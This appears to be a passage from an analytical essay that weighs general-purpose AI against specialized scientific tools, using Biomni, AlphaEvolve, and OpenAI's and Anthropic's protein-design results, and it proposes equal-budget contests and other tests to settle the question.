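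Biomni's tests show how much the tools add to a general model. Across the eight kinds of task, Biomni scored on average 402.3% higher than the language model alone, or about five times as high. It also scored 43.0% higher than an agent that could write and run code but lacked Biomni's full design. The first figure may overstate the improvement, because one task on which the language model alone scored almost nothing can dominate an average of ratios.

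On 52 difficult exam questions, the language model alone got 6.0% right, the coding agent 12.8% and Biomni 17.3%. More than half of Biomni's improvement over the language model alone came from letting the model run code, and its lead over the coding agent was only about two questions. Its advantage was much clearer on questions that required searching biological databases, where it scored 74.4%, compared with 40.8% for the coding agent and 74.7% for human experts.

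These tests do not show how much the general model adds to the tools. To show that, they would have to compare Biomni with a biologist who had the same tools, or with the best specialized program for each task. Huang and colleagues left specialized methods out of the exam and database tests because they wanted to compare generalists.

### Replacing the language model

A better test for systems like AlphaEvolve is to keep the scoring function but replace the language model with a weaker one. Much worse results would mean the stronger model was contributing something important, whereas if the results barely change, the system's success comes mostly from scoring and search.

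Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication. It did significantly worse with only a small model. It also did worse when they gave the model the same starting program every time, so that it could not build on earlier successes. However, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, had not benefited from larger models.

Other systems give mixed results too. *X-evolve* (2025) used six language models of very different sizes on one mathematical problem, and all but one of them did about equally well. Its developers think that following instructions mattered more than prior knowledge. Tanveer (2026), in *LEVI*, tested a system that sends about 90% of its requests to a small model and the rest to a larger one. He then removed the larger model and gave both versions the same budget of 50 cents:

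| Task | Small and large models | Small model only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering database transactions | 64.7 | 67.4 |
| Running jobs on cheap, interruptible computers | About 50–52 | About 50–52 |
| Balancing work between processors | 63.9 | 57.2 |

The transactions task needed only small improvements to one kind of algorithm, so paying for a larger model was a waste. The work-balancing task required a different kind of algorithm, which the small model never found. Tanveer ran each version only three times, so the small model's lead on the first task could easily be due to chance.

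The search method mattered at least as much. With the same small model and the same number of tests, the final score on the transactions task ranged from 54.4 to 67.6 depending on the search software. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) likewise used one model throughout, to write programs that manage mobile networks, and allowed 64 proposals per run. Results kept improving when the model received scores and could build on earlier programs, but repeated prompting without feedback gained little after the first few attempts.

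These experiments compare stronger general-purpose models with weaker ones. Even the small models had learned from broad data, so their good results do not show that broad training is unnecessary. *Decision Tree Induction Through LLMs via Semantically-Aware Evolution* (2025) comes closer to testing whether breadth matters. It removed information about the meaning of the data from the prompts, so the model could not use what it knew about the subject, and the search became less efficient.

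The simplest comparison would make random changes without a language model and run the same number of tests. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that improve their own code or settings for recommending and ranking items. The audit found that none of them had been compared with a random search on an equal budget. Without that comparison, developers can't tell how much of such a system's success comes from the model and how much from making many attempts.

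### How each side claims hybrids

Aguirre counts hybrids as tools. In *Keep the Future Human*, he adds that no single component would be close to AGI, even if the whole were highly general and capable. AlphaEvolve fits this description quite well. In its developers' diagram, a human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?".

But limiting a system's components does not limit what the whole system can do. AlphaEvolve's central loop, which takes six lines of code in outline, turns a model that only answers prompts into a system that works for thousands of steps. Aguirre raises this concern about oracles. People therefore have to control the complete system, including what it may run. Scripps AI Enablement warns that Biomni by default runs the code its language model writes with system privileges, so a mistake could affect much more than the analysis.

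Developers present hybrids as steps towards a general scientist. Huang and colleagues imagine "virtual AI biologists" working alongside human ones. Kohli calls today's AI "a tool in the hands of scientists", but expects a transition to agents that generate their own hypotheses. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's new Gemma model helped discover a new cancer treatment pathway* quotes the C2S-Scale team calling its result "a blueprint for a new kind of biological discovery", which depends on building larger models.

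Biomni is good evidence that general-purpose models can choose and operate specialized tools, a skill that a general AI scientist would need. It is weaker evidence that such a scientist is close, because people gave Biomni its questions and checked its answers. C2S-Scale's blueprint is for larger models of cells, which could succeed without leading to a general AI scientist.

### Breadth without autonomy

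If hybrid systems need a broad model but not an autonomous one, critics can no longer rely on systems as narrow as AlphaFold, and developers lose the part of their case for AGI that depends on it acting autonomously.

Autonomy helps more when a system's results can be scored automatically. AlphaEvolve tests far too many programs for a person to approve each one, but nobody needs to because people approved the scoring function in advance. The AI co-scientist and Robin had no such function for their hypotheses, so people had to choose between them and test them. An agent that acts alone saves less time in that kind of work because somebody must still check what it did. A scientist could probably review Biomni's 6 to 24 steps and still keep most of the time saved.

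Human control might then hinder science fairly little, but Aguirre's limit on computing power could hinder it more, since AlphaEvolve did better with stronger models. However, the results so far don't require a looser limit. AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 and the Biomni tests used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from about early 2025 and so within the range that Aguirre thinks people may be able to manage. The strongest evidence that a limit would hinder science comes from the much more capable models that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026.

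## Direct comparisons, and observations that would settle the question

General-purpose models have overtaken specialized ones in mathematics, where software can check the answers. Protein design is a harder test, because specialized models are already good at it and a design succeeds only if the protein works in the laboratory. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published the closest thing yet to a direct comparison of general-purpose and specialized models in protein design. The study is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, and most of its figures are OpenAI's own.

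OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* explains why the company wanted one model to do the work of several. Specialized models accept only certain kinds of input, and adding a new kind usually means changing their software or retraining them. With GPT-6.2, a researcher only has to change the prompt. For example, when the team knew which two atoms joined a small molecule to a protein, they could tell the model and ask how the rest of the molecule would fit.

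### Proteins tested in the laboratory

To design a protein, a scientist usually chooses a three-dimensional shape and then finds a sequence of amino acids that will fold into it. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins, each marked with the place to attach. It wrote code that generated shapes for minibinders, small proteins that stick to a target. SolubleMPNN, a specialized model, then proposed the sequences, and other specialized models helped choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 of them, and 35 bound.

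In a second experiment GPT-6.2 wrote the sequences itself, for shapes that it was given. It also redesigned the parts of antibodies that grip their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) gives the results:

| What GPT-6.2 designed | Tested | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes of new minibinders for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| Sequences for known minibinders of MDM2 | 88 | 75 (85%) |
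| Sequences for known minibinders of VEGF-A | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Sequences for known minibinders of PD-1 | 59 | 8 (14%) |
| Sequences for three unpublished shapes | 107 | 14 (13%) |
| Binding loops of six small antibodies | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The highest rates come from tasks where the model started with a protein that already bound its target. An antibody can often still bind its target after many small changes, so the 70% rate on those tasks is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. The unpublished shapes are better evidence, because the model could not have learned about them from published work. For one of these shapes, it proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding.

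The 11% rate for new minibinders is lower than the rates in the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialized model that generates protein shapes. OpenAI replies that such rates depend on how strictly a team filters its designs and how it defines binding. That is true, but specialized models also filtered GPT-6.2's designs, so its rate depends partly on them. A fair comparison would put shapes from both models through the same sequence program, filters and laboratory test. Eighteen of the 35 successes were for a single target, IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA, so a different choice of five targets could have given a very different total.

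None of these proteins is a drug yet. A protein can attach to its target without changing what the target does, and researchers would still have to find out how selective, stable and safe each one is.

### Contests on a computer

OpenAI compared general models with specialized ones on 14 kinds of protein task. For most of the work, it gave the general models basic coding tools but restricted their access to the internet and to specialized AI. An unreleased research model matched or beat the specialized ones on many of the tasks. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效* adds the figures for docking, the task of predicting where and how a small molecule attaches to a protein.

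| Task | General-purpose model | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a required fragment | 43.7% (research model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall shape | 18.9% (research model) | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Docking a small molecule | About 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a whole protein's structure, average score out of 1 | 0.38 (research model), 0.26 (GPT-6.2) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

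The lead over Proteina is too small to mean much on a set of 200 problems. The lead over RFdiffusion is larger but comes from a preliminary analysis of 30 problems, and protein designers were already using a newer version, RFdiffusion3, in August. The docking win is the most striking, but it is over only one program, and the strongest specialist programs may be private. For example, outsiders cannot enter Isomorphic Labs' latest software in a contest.

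The general models did far worse at AlphaFold's own task. The usual measure is the TM-score. A program lays the predicted structure over the real one as closely as it can, measures the distance *d*<sub>i</sub> between the two positions of each amino acid, and calculates

TM = (1/*L*) Σ 1 / (1 + (*d*<sub>i</sub>/*d*<sub>0</sub>)²)

where *L* is the number of amino acids and *d*<sub>0</sub> is a distance that grows with the size of the protein. For a protein of 150 amino acids it is about 4.6 ångströms, so an amino acid that is 4.6 ångströms out of place earns half a point. Unrelated proteins typically score below 0.2, and biologists usually take a score above 0.5 to mean that two structures have the same overall fold.

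HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026) gives an average of 0.16 for the older GPT-5.6. That is about what a random guess at the fold would earn. GPT-6.2 improved on it by 0.10 and the research model by a further 0.12. At 0.12 a step, the general models would need

(0.93 − 0.38) / 0.12 ≈ 4.6

or about five more steps to reach ESMFold2. Three points are too few to support a forecast, though, and progress could speed up once a model reliably finds the right fold or stall before it does. The trend does show that the weakness is not fixed.

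A general-purpose agent also doesn't need to close this gap to be useful, because it can run ESMFold2, which is fully open-source, with no restrictions on commercial use (Scientific American, *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*, 2026). Hassabis expects general systems to keep using specialized tools in this way.

### What the models had learned from

OpenAI has not disclosed which biological data it used to train the GPT-6 models. HeadTopics reports that, according to *Nature*, this makes it hard to tell whether the models are recalling training data or solving new problems. Some researchers told the journal that general models might eventually surpass specialized ones such as AlphaFold, while others questioned how much the models understand the physics and chemistry of proteins.

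Xinming Tu, a researcher at the company Phylo, had tested a few weeks earlier whether language models had been trained on protein sequences. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave models the beginnings of 668 little-studied proteins from bacteria and other microbes and asked for the next amino acid. He then repeated the test with each protein's amino acids shuffled. The difference in accuracy measures how much a model's predictions depend on the order of the amino acids.

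Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones, a difference of 45 points. The difference was 32.5 points for ProGen3-3B, the best open specialized model in the test, and below 3 points for every GPT model. The latest Claude models also did better on larger protein families, as expected if they had learned from sequences, and they could still predict 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026.

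Tu concludes that Anthropic trained the latest Claude models on protein sequences at scale. If he is right, Claude's result fits neither side's argument well. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system has less capacity for each task when it takes on many, yet a model that also writes software and proves theorems beat models trained only on proteins. Claude may be much larger than those models, so a fair test of their argument would compare models of the same size. But breadth didn't give Claude the skill, because models that were just as broad but lacked the protein data could barely do the task.

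The same test makes OpenAI's results somewhat more convincing. GPT-6.2 shows no sign of having learned protein sequences in bulk, so its designs probably did not come from such learning. Its training data could still have included text about binders for PD-L1 or VEGF-A, two heavily studied proteins. Tu used obscure proteins because famous ones are printed in many papers that may be in a model's training data.

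Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, makes a weaker claim than the preprint's title. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that she called the work a proof of principle and said that key stages still need specialized systems. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI*, cites the Zurich structural biologist Martin Pačesa, who thinks specialized models will stay ahead on most individual tasks. His forecast is compatible with OpenAI's best argument, that one adaptable model may be worth more than a slightly better tool for each task.

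### Specialized training on top of a general model

Developers can also take a general-purpose model and train it further for one field. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, its biology model beat the company's general models of the time in chemistry, protein understanding, experiment design and the use of scientific tools. On BixBench, a set of problems in biological data analysis, it scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.4, at 75.1% against 73.2%. So specialization helped a broad model, though on that test it helped less than one might expect from a separate product.

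Anthropic's protein-binding project combined the two kinds of AI in another way. Horsman points out in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (2026) that Claude found binders for 14 of 15 targets by running specialized models that protein designers already use every day, including RFdiffusion3 and ProteinMPNN. Claude's instructions, about 30,000 tokens long, explained which tools to use, when to use them and which scores to trust. The run took 12,500 hours of computing on H100 chips, and Horsman guesses that the laboratory tests cost more than $100,000.

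Claude's hit rates of roughly 22% to 35% were higher than the 11% for GPT-6.2's minibinders, but the targets and filters differed, so this is not a direct comparison of the models. Still, the combination of a general model, specialized tools and written human expertise has produced the better laboratory results so far. Neither study shows how a team of human experts would have done with the same budget.

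### What each side should predict

A test is useful if critics and developers expect different results. Critics here are those who hold the strong version of their view, that specialized tools can deliver almost all the benefits of general AI. Developers here are those who think most of the harder problems need general AI.

| Observation | What the critics should expect | What the developers should expect | Feasible now? |
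|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with specialized tools compete against a general agent on the same budget | The experts win or draw on most problems | The agent wins more often, especially when a problem spans several fields | Yes |
| Specialized AI tackles problems with little data or no clear score | It solves many of them once people have framed them well | It rarely succeeds without a general system | Partly |
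| General models take on tasks that specialists now do best | Specialists stay ahead, or lose by too little to matter | General models overtake them on task after task | Yes |
| New treatments and products reach the public | Most come from specialized tools and human teams | General AI produces many that tools alone would not have | Only slowly |
| A model with an early knowledge cutoff looks for general relativity | Success is unnecessary for most benefits | A sufficiently general system succeeds | In a limited form |

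People who think something other than intelligence holds science back predict that neither kind of AI will change the fourth row much unless trials, data and incentives change too.

### Contests on equal budgets

The most informative test that anyone could run soon would compare at least three entrants: human experts with specialized tools, a general agent with the same tools, and a general agent without them. A two-way contest would mix up several questions. Comparing the experts with the agent that has tools would show whether the agent adds anything to what experts and tools already achieve. Comparing the two agents would show how much of the result comes from the tools.

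The contest would not have to be enormous. Suppose the true hit rates of two entrants in protein design are 11% and 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the organisers would need to test about

7.84 × (0.11 × 0.89 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.11)² ≈ 250

designs from each. Onava tested 322 in OpenAI's first experiment alone. The formula treats the designs as independent, however, and results for the same target tend to rise and fall together. Claude's hit rates ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the target, so the organisers would need to spread the designs over many targets, and probably make more of them.

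A weather forecasting test would be cheaper. Organisers could give a general agent and specialists the weather records that GraphCast learned from and the same fixed amount of computing power, and ask each side to build a forecasting system. Both would then forecast next month's weather, which could not be in the training data. The agent would almost certainly build a specialised model, and if it won, that would support Amodei's idea that part of the value of general AI lies in the narrow tools it creates.

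Each side has a way to dismiss a loss. Developers can say that the next model will win, which has often been true. Critics can say that an agent working on a task that people set, with a score that people chose, is still a tool. Both could also dispute the budget. If the organisers count the full cost of training the general model, it will look far too expensive for any one task, but if they ignore that cost, they will greatly understate what the agent costs. The organisers could reduce this dispute by publishing two results, one that counts only the cost of the contest and one that adds a share of the training cost based on how widely people use the model.

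### Specialized success with little data

A specialized success on a problem with little data and no clear score would change a reader's estimate far more than another success like AlphaFold. Two studies from late 2026 show progress on problems with little data. *ProTEUS* (2026) introduces a specialized model that predicts how mutations will affect a protein's performance. On 19 sets of measurements kept out of its training, the model ranked mutants more accurately than the other models tested. In a second test, 75.4% of its top ten choices for each protein were at least as good as the average mutant, compared with 64.6% for an earlier method.

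*Linear Fitness Subspace in Protein Language Models Enables Sample-Efficient Directed Evolution* (2026) measures how far a few experiments go. Without any measurements of the protein in question, the best existing model's ranking had an average correlation of 0.597 with the true one. A new method reached 0.686 after learning from 5% of the mutants and 0.825 after learning from half of them. The first 5% therefore brought

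(0.686 − 0.597) / (0.825 − 0.597) ≈ 39%

of the improvement that ten times as much data brought.

This is useful to a laboratory that can afford only a few experiments, but data are scarce only in a limited sense. The models had already learned from huge numbers of protein sequences, and *ProTEUS* had also learned from mutation experiments on other proteins. The task also has an unambiguous score. RNA structure would be a somewhat better test, because scientists know far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. Developers could still attribute a success there to methods from protein folding, because RNA folding is similar enough for those methods to carry over.

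The hardest part is finding a test that has no ready-made score but that people can still judge. Choosing targets for new drugs may be one. Specialized programs and general models could each make sealed predictions about which drugs in current mid-stage trials will work, and the trial results would show which predictions were right over the next few years. If specialized programs did well, the critics would have an example outside the kind of problem that DeepMind selects. If neither kind did better than drug companies already do, Javorsky's complaint about poor data would look stronger.

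### General models overtaking specialists

General models have already overtaken specialized ones in mathematics and perhaps in docking. To find out how far this extends, researchers can repeat OpenAI's 14 tasks with each new generation of models. They should use proteins that became public after the models' training ended, as Tu did with 56 of them, and compare the models with the best specialized software available. General models could also enter CASP, the protein-structure prediction contest that AlphaFold won, which already hides the answers from entrants.

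Developers would also have to disclose the models' training data. If a general model overtakes a specialist only after its developers add the specialist's data, the success shows that one network can learn many specialties. That would be convenient for users, but it would not show that broad knowledge helps with any of them. Comparing two models that differ only in whether their training data included protein sequences would give better evidence, but the cost makes this hard for anyone except the largest AI companies.

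Even a complete victory on existing tasks could leave the extra benefit of general AI small. ESMFold2 averages 0.93 on a scale that ends at 1, so a perfect general model would add at most

1 − 0.93 = 0.07

to the average on those proteins. It would add much more on problems that specialists cannot solve at all, such as those that need ideas from several fields. Critics can therefore accept a general model's win in structure prediction without giving up much. They would find it harder to explain a long list of problems on which good specialized teams had failed and general agents succeeded.

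### Benefits outside the laboratory

Most readers probably care more about this observation than the others, but it will take the longest to get. Approval of zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill designed with specialized software, would support the weak version of the critics' case, which most developers already accept. It wouldn't show whether general AI could have found a better pill or found one sooner.

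A fairer comparison would follow many drug projects from the start and record which kinds of AI each used. Researchers could then compare how long the projects took to reach human trials and how many of their drugs worked. Ambitious companies may adopt every new tool at once, so a simple comparison could exaggerate AI's effect, just as AlphaFold's users may have been unusually productive before they adopted it. A large company could avoid this problem by randomly assigning general agents to some of its projects.

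Every camp can excuse slow progress. Developers can say that truly general AI does not exist yet, or that regulators held back its discoveries. Aguirre can say that companies spent their money on the wrong kind of AI. These excuses would be less convincing if each side named in advance the stage at which it expects to see a difference. Hassabis and Amodei should expect general AI to increase the number of good drug candidates before it increases the number of approvals, and people can count those candidates within a few years.

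Industrial uses could provide an answer sooner. A better enzyme for a factory or a cheaper laboratory process does not need a five-year trial on patients, and a company can measure its savings directly.

### Einstein's problem

Hassabis's test of whether a model trained only on pre-1910 knowledge can find general relativity targets the ability that AlphaFold's success tells us least about, the invention of a new framework. A pass would also be easier to recognise than most new theories. Astronomers in 1910 already knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly more than Newton's theory allows. General relativity predicts that an orbit turns by an extra angle of

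6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²))

on each circuit, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass of the Sun, *c* the speed of light, *a* half the length of the orbit and *e* a measure of how stretched it is. For Mercury this comes to about 43 seconds of arc a century, which matches the discrepancy. A model that produced the right equations could derive the same number.

Researchers could attempt this now, but a failure would not mean much. Far less text survives from before 1910 than modern models learn from, so the model might fail because it reasoned poorly in general. A success could also be misleading. A scanned book may contain a modern introduction, and people who know the answer may reveal it in their questions, as Penadés and Costa's paper partly did for the AI co-scientist. The model would also start with Einstein's special relativity of 1905 and his first thoughts about gravity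 from 1907, which were already steps toward general relativity.

A more recent cutoff would avoid the shortage of text. Researchers could train a full-sized model on everything up to, for example, the end of 2022 and ask it to predict the most important ideas biologists or physicists would have in the next three years. They would have to count its wrong ideas as well as its right ones, since ten thousand hypotheses would probably include a few good ones by chance. Limiting the model to 20 would make the result much easier to interpret and better reflect the choice a laboratory with a fixed budget has to make.
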